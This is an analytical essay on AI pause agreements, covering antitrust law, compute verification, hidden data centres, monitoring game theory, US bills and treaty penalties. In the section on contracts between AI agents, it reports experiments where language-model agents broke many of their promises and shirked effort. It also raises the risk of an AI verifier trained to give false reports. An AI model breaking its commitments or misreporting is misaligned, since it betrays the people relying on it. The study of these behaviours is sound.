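Some critics think the calls were mainly self-serving. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, everybody would know that the calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an earlier opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compared such rules to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics.

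Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which Karpf considers the leader of the race. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. He also expects the companies to capture the embedded evaluators, because a poorly paid evaluator with a desk at Anthropic will eventually apply for a job there. He points out that bank supervisors have authority because the government requires banks to admit them.

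A leader gains from a rule that freezes everyone in place. This explains Amodei's essay better than it explains the endorsements from companies that Karpf thinks are behind. Berkowitz suggests that voluntary restraint may be the only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, a motive all four might share. Congress was under pressure to act, with elections less than two months away.

Anthropic has since accepted some of the costs Sacks dared it to bear, but the commercial cost of caution is hard to judge. AI shares fell in the week after the September essay, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* predicted that the market would discourage a slowdown. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay. One day's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not panic.

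### Competition law

The companies also face obstacles to making a deal, the clearest being competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. American courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it. A joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing products. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how the legal risk depends on the design of the pause.

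| Kind of pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Moderate |
| The companies sign a pause agreement with each other | High |
| A law requires companies to stop at set danger levels | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

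Felstead points out that the commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating that make a pause effective also help to prove an illegal agreement. A safety argument may not help the companies, because the Supreme Court once rejected engineers' claim that competing on price would endanger the public. Companies that lose such a case can owe three times the damage they caused. Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so the companies could not count on a court to hold one another to the agreement.

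The bargaining-cost view is partly right here, because antitrust law makes it risky even to discuss terms. AI agents would not remove this risk, because a pause negotiated by the companies' software would still be an agreement between competitors. The government could remove it at little expense. The Justice Department already lets companies ask in advance whether it objects to a joint project. ProMarket recommends this process for AI companies, partly to keep a safety coalition from becoming a cartel.

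Competition law can explain why no joint speed limit followed the September endorsements. It explains less about how much each company did on its own, since those steps were legal all along. Altman said that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

### Hidden costs and absent parties

Companies also know things about their own models that their rivals do not. Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, while Lifland thought it would delay dangerous capabilities by days. Both could be right, since Amodei was considering Anthropic's position in the market and Lifland when the technology would arrive. But a rival asked to match the delay cannot easily tell how much Anthropic has conceded. This kind of private information is central to the holdout view, and a company could use it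 to demand an exemption from a joint pause.

No Chinese company joined the September calls. China's foreign ministry dismissed them as "fearmongering", and Amodei had warned in his essay that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world, which was unlikely to encourage talks. Sacks had argued in August that American rules would handicap the United States because China would not adopt them (Fortune, 2026). Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he puts at six to twelve months at most.

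China resembles the newcomer to a fishery, because its companies gain ground when others hold back. The two governments can reach smaller agreements. During a state visit in September, they set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei thinks the easiest next step would be a ban on narrow uses such as building biological weapons, followed by joint testing standards and finally a speed limit on AI that improves itself. This order has more to do with how much a government would gain by cheating than with how hard the terms would be to write.

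Finally, the parties disagree about how dangerous AI is. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small" and calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, so he wants a pause and an international deal. Trump has said that "very negative forces" are stoking fears about AI.

Such a disagreement can decide the outcome even if everybody is honest. Suppose one company puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% and its rival puts it at 20%. Both value winning at 10, losing at −10 and a catastrophe at −100. The cautious company would pause if the other did. The optimistic one expects to gain 7.8 by racing against a rival that pauses, so it races, and the cautious one then does better to race as well. But even the optimistic company expects to lose 2 if both race and nothing if both pause. It would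 therefore have good reason to sign a pact to pause, and also good reason to break it unless the other company could detect and punish cheating.

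## Can AI make agreements enforceable?

In 2019, members of an online forum discussed whether AIs would cooperate more easily than people, and whether enforcement was the hard part. One thought the big obstacle for people was bargaining over how to split the gains, as when two children fight over a toy or a couple argues about the dishes. Another replied that enforcing a deal is usually harder. Employees of a large company would all gain from agreeing to stop shirking and fighting for influence, but nobody could enforce the agreement. Academics chase publications partly because universities can easily reward published papers but have no reliable way to reward work on the most important problems.

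They also disagreed about war. The first participant argued that two countries that both knew who would win would skip the fighting and settle. The other asked him to suppose that country A had a 90% chance of conquering country B in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. The countries could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if A lost the roll it could still invade, so its chance of conquering B would rise from 90% to 99%. B could surrender in return for compensation, but then nothing would stop A from taking the compensation back.

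AI would help B here only if it made cheating easier to detect, let A bind itself beforehand, or made A easier to punish afterwards. Better bargaining does not help B.

### Checking the chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, so most proposals for verifying AI agreements start by counting chips. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model above a certain size. Each would declare its chips and data centres, and the other's inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart thought this could begin immediately if governments allowed the visits.

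The inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In one method, compute accounting, the data centre logs every job and the inspectors rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the confirmed jobs account for 99% of them, the remaining 72,000 chip-hours would keep only 100 chips busy for the month, too few for a large training run. Inspectors could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could still answer users' questions but the groups could not exchange the much larger amounts of data needed to train a model together.

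Other proposals build verification into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor", a small chip sealed in with the AI chip that would certify what the AI chip had done and disable it after any tampering. Rivals would worry about back doors, so each side could build one of two processors, and the device would lock whenever their results differed. Inspectors would also test a random sample. If they tested one device in 1,000, a country that slipped in 1,000 doctored devices would have a 63% chance of being caught. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the processors inside.

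Much of this technology is not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the options into six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement alone. Three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews, and spying. These need little preparation, but a state with enough loyal employees might defeat them. The other three rely on features inside the chips or on devices attached to them. Until engineers solve a long list of problems, a determined state could probably get around these. Scher and Thiergart expected that more access for inspectors could often make up for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

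AI could take over some of that work, such as comparing logs and watching camera footage. Governments don't want foreign inspectors to read their code, but an AI that both sides trusted might be able to examine it and report only whether its owner had kept the rule. Scher and Thiergart warn that this depends on favourable developments in AI. Each side would also have to be sure that the other had not trained the AI to give false reports.

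### Hidden data centres

These checks cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that hidden chips are the weakest point. They measure a site's size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that cost about $30,000 in 2025. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a small building. One program that searched satellite images found all the data centres above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

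These limits matter for the treaty drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and, outside monitored sites, clusters of more than 16 H100s. If an H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and half of them are useful, 1,000 H100s would pass the training limit in just over three weeks, in a building indistinguishable from a supermarket in satellite images.

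Inspectors would therefore do better to track chips than to search for buildings. A few factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each new one from the factory to a registered data centre. They would also have to find the chips already sold. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

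Progress in AI makes detection harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A project that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 370 in three years. Their treaty would therefore also ban research that makes frontier AI more capable. They think inspectors could police the ban through interviews and whistleblowers because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the research. This would work less well as AI does more of the research.

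### How much monitoring is enough

An agreement can survive imperfect detection if cheats run a high enough risk. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, worked out how much monitoring would keep two rival countries to a pause. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly races while the other pauses gets 3.2 if it overtakes its rival. If the rival finds out in time, it starts racing too, and the cheat gets only 1. With p as the chance of discovery in time, cheating does not pay if

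3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p ≤ 2.5,

which means that p must be at least 32%.

Monitoring has a cost. Write m for the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret project, and suppose that this costs each country 27m. If the cheat needs w months to overtake, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383. Pausing together gives each country 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. That buys at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556 discoveries a month, so the agreement can hold only if

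w ≥ 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.9 months.

More generally, the agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than the pause is worth to it.

The time w shrinks during the pause because the gap in ability stays the same while both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later has more chips to close the gap with. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the follower starts six months behind the leader. The follower would need 12 months to overtake a leader that stood still, because it learns mostly by copying and has less to copy as it gets closer.

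| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to overtake | Cost of enough monitoring | Each country's payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, each country would do better to race than to pay for enough monitoring. If the two countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, pausing together becomes safer and so more valuable, and the agreement can last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8. Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months, so a country that began cheating after month 31.8 could not overtake before the other restarted anyway. But if monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. If the leader took two months to restart, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

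Gan chose the payoffs behind these dates as an illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The useful result is that the countries need faster detection as the pause goes on, even if the gap between them does not narrow. In the repeated games of pollution cuts, patient parties could deter a cheat even if they caught it years later, but that does not work if the cheat has already won by then.

The standard is also low. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared for its survival would want that chance to be lower. Holding it to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Gan's cost also leaves out the danger of openness. He cites an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because a state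 that lets others check its weapons may make itself easier to attack. AI that made inspections cheaper and less revealing could therefore help a lot, probably more than AI that negotiated better terms.

### Contracts between AI agents

AI agents could also commit themselves in advance by writing contracts that software carries out. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues tested this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) with a board game for two players, both run by the same language model. The players cross a board of red and blue squares and use up a chip of the matching colour to enter each one, but one player has the red chips and the other the blue. Each gets 20 points for reaching the far corner and 5 for every chip left over. They can promise to use their own chips for each other's moves, but nothing makes them keep the promise.

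Six models played on 80 boards. When they could only make promises, the models failed to keep 32% of them on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model made by Alibaba. In another version, the players first negotiated who would pay for which squares. A separate model recorded the agreement as structured data, and the game moved the chips automatically. A player who could not pay scored zero. The average combined score rose from 77% of the maximum to 89%.

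On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the corner 61% of the time with promises alone and 79% with coded contracts. When the agreement stayed in ordinary language and a judge model interpreted it at each move, both reached it 46% of the time. The players often treated the contract as sufficient and turned down further trades they needed.

Coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% on boards where one player could finish alone, but did not significantly raise the stronger player's. The stronger players signed anyway, though a company in that position might not.

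The experiment is good evidence that binding promises help when players could otherwise break their agreements, though it tested only two players at a time and used models that are now well behind the best. The game also controlled all the players' chips, so it could always take what a player owed. Enforcing a pause agreement would require some way to control the computer chips in a rival's data centre.

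### What a contract cannot observe

Even a self-enforcing contract can act only on the information it receives. Suppose a lake can safely yield 100 fish in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and the fishers can tell which kind of year it is but their contract has no data on this. No single cap suits both kinds of year, since a cap of 40 wastes 60 fish in a good year and a cap of 100 ruins the lake in a bad one if the fishers take all they are allowed.

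Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, prove a general version of this. If a contract cannot distinguish some future situations that call for different actions, self-interested parties suffer a loss that no rule written in the same terms can remove. The proof assumes that, in some of those situations, no available rule makes the best outcome stable, and this assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not apply if a contract can cover every situation or attach unlimited rewards to the right outcome.

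Their experiments show how large the loss can be. Five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, played prisoner's dilemmas in which each agent chose whether to cooperate and how much effort to make, and a contract could depend only on the first choice. When the researchers told agents to maximise their own payoff and enforced the contract, the agents cooperated 82% of the time but reached the best joint outcome only about 40% of the time, because they put in too little effort. They reached it 10% of the time with a written but unenforced contract, and never when they had no contract and no way to communicate. Agents told to maximise the group's total payoff nearly always reached the best joint outcome, even without a contract.

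In a fishing game, the agents could talk in every version, so written agreements could be compared with talk alone. An unenforced agreement increased the group's earnings, but an enforced one did not. The agents capped their catch far below what the lake could sustain, and when a contract was clearly inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers need to build agents that care about the group. However, a single selfish agent can ruin such a group, so the members would need a way to check one another. The researchers suggest that agents could read each other's code before cooperating.

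Scher and Thiergart suggested that developers could build AI systems that refuse to help violate an international agreement. They thought this would probably be feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A guarantee processor could also commit a chip to future behaviour, such as running only licensed jobs. But somebody has to control the licences, and Aarne and Petrie warn that a deliberate flaw could let one bloc restrict another's chips. These commitments also depend on detecting violations, since a country could show inspectors an obedient system and run a different one elsewhere.

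### Laws that could block a model

A government can penalise companies in its country whether or not they have signed anything. A law would stop a company from free riding on its rivals' caution, and it would avoid the antitrust trouble of a pact between competitors. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

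By early December members of Congress had proposed three other bills. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block a release, and limit how fast AI capabilities grow |
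| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that a model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to enforcing a slower pace. A company can use a new model to speed up its own research without releasing it, so a licence for releases would not stop a race inside the laboratories. The Act would have models tested before internal use too, and would make developers liable for harm their models caused to others without being instructed to. Hashim and colleagues think its biggest weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

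Each bill also works only if the government uses its powers. A president who believes that whoever wins the AI race wins everything will hesitate to halt the leading American company while Chinese companies continue. The government would then face the same incentives the companies did. American law also cannot penalise a Chinese laboratory in China.

### Penalties between states

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues tries to fill this gap. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run it. Members would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. If anyone worked towards superintelligence anyway, the response would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to disrupting the project by other means.

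This might deter a smaller country if two superpowers opposed it together. It is much less clear who would punish the superpowers. If one cheated, the other could impose sanctions or go back to racing, but the cheater would hardly agree in council to its own punishment. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to choose between letting a secret project continue and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

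Work on verification often covers how to detect a breach but not how to respond to one. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response open, and Aarne and Petrie assume that some kind of retaliation will deter any breach that states can detect. Detection alone may be enough in a stag hunt, where each country wants to pause as long as the other does. It may also be enough when a government did not want the breach and can stop it, as China did with the factories making CFC-11. It fails when a government gains by racing alone and expects the others not to respond.

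A threat to resume racing can be empty. In Gan's main example, the paused country restarts because it gets 1 from racing and only 0.6 from standing still while its rival advances. But Gan also tried the risks from the scenario his model builds on, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With those risks, the leader would rather let its rival pull ahead than race, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating at first. After about six months, safety research lowers the risk enough to make the threat believable. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

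A lower chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating if the cheat faced a penalty on top of the race. Suppose that sanctions reduced a cheat's payoff by an extra 1 after discovery in Gan's main example. A 22% chance of discovery would then deter cheating, instead of 32%, and the agreement could last until about month 30 instead of month 18.9. This assumes the other country would impose the sanctions even though it would also lose some trade.

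### Chip supply as leverage

Withholding chips is a penalty that fits the problem more closely. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of those chips, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that goes with them. If these firms' home governments joined an agreement, its members could cut off chips to any country that stayed out.

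Like the ozone treaty's trade ban, this penalty would serve the members' own purpose, since an outsider without chips cannot race. Members would lose sales, yet they would have a strong reason to carry out the threat. But outsiders would keep the chips they already had, and smuggling could weaken the penalty. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over allegations that Nvidia chips had reached China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had not known about it, according to Hashim and colleagues.

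The leverage also works mainly in one direction, because the companies that dominate the supply are based in the United States or in countries close to it. China could not easily use chips to punish an American breach. The United States already restricts exports of its best AI chips to China, and a penalty that applies anyway gives China no reason to join or comply. The United States could instead offer to lift the restrictions. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could verify how a buyer used its chips, governments might not need to ban sales to whole countries.

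But more chips would also make it easier for China to cheat. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind in ability but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to overtake a paused leader, instead of 12. A pause could not begin at the original cost of monitoring, but it could at half that cost, because the minimum time needed to catch a cheat would fall to about 3.4 months. The United States could therefore safely offer chips in return for a pause only if it had a cheap way to check what China did with them.
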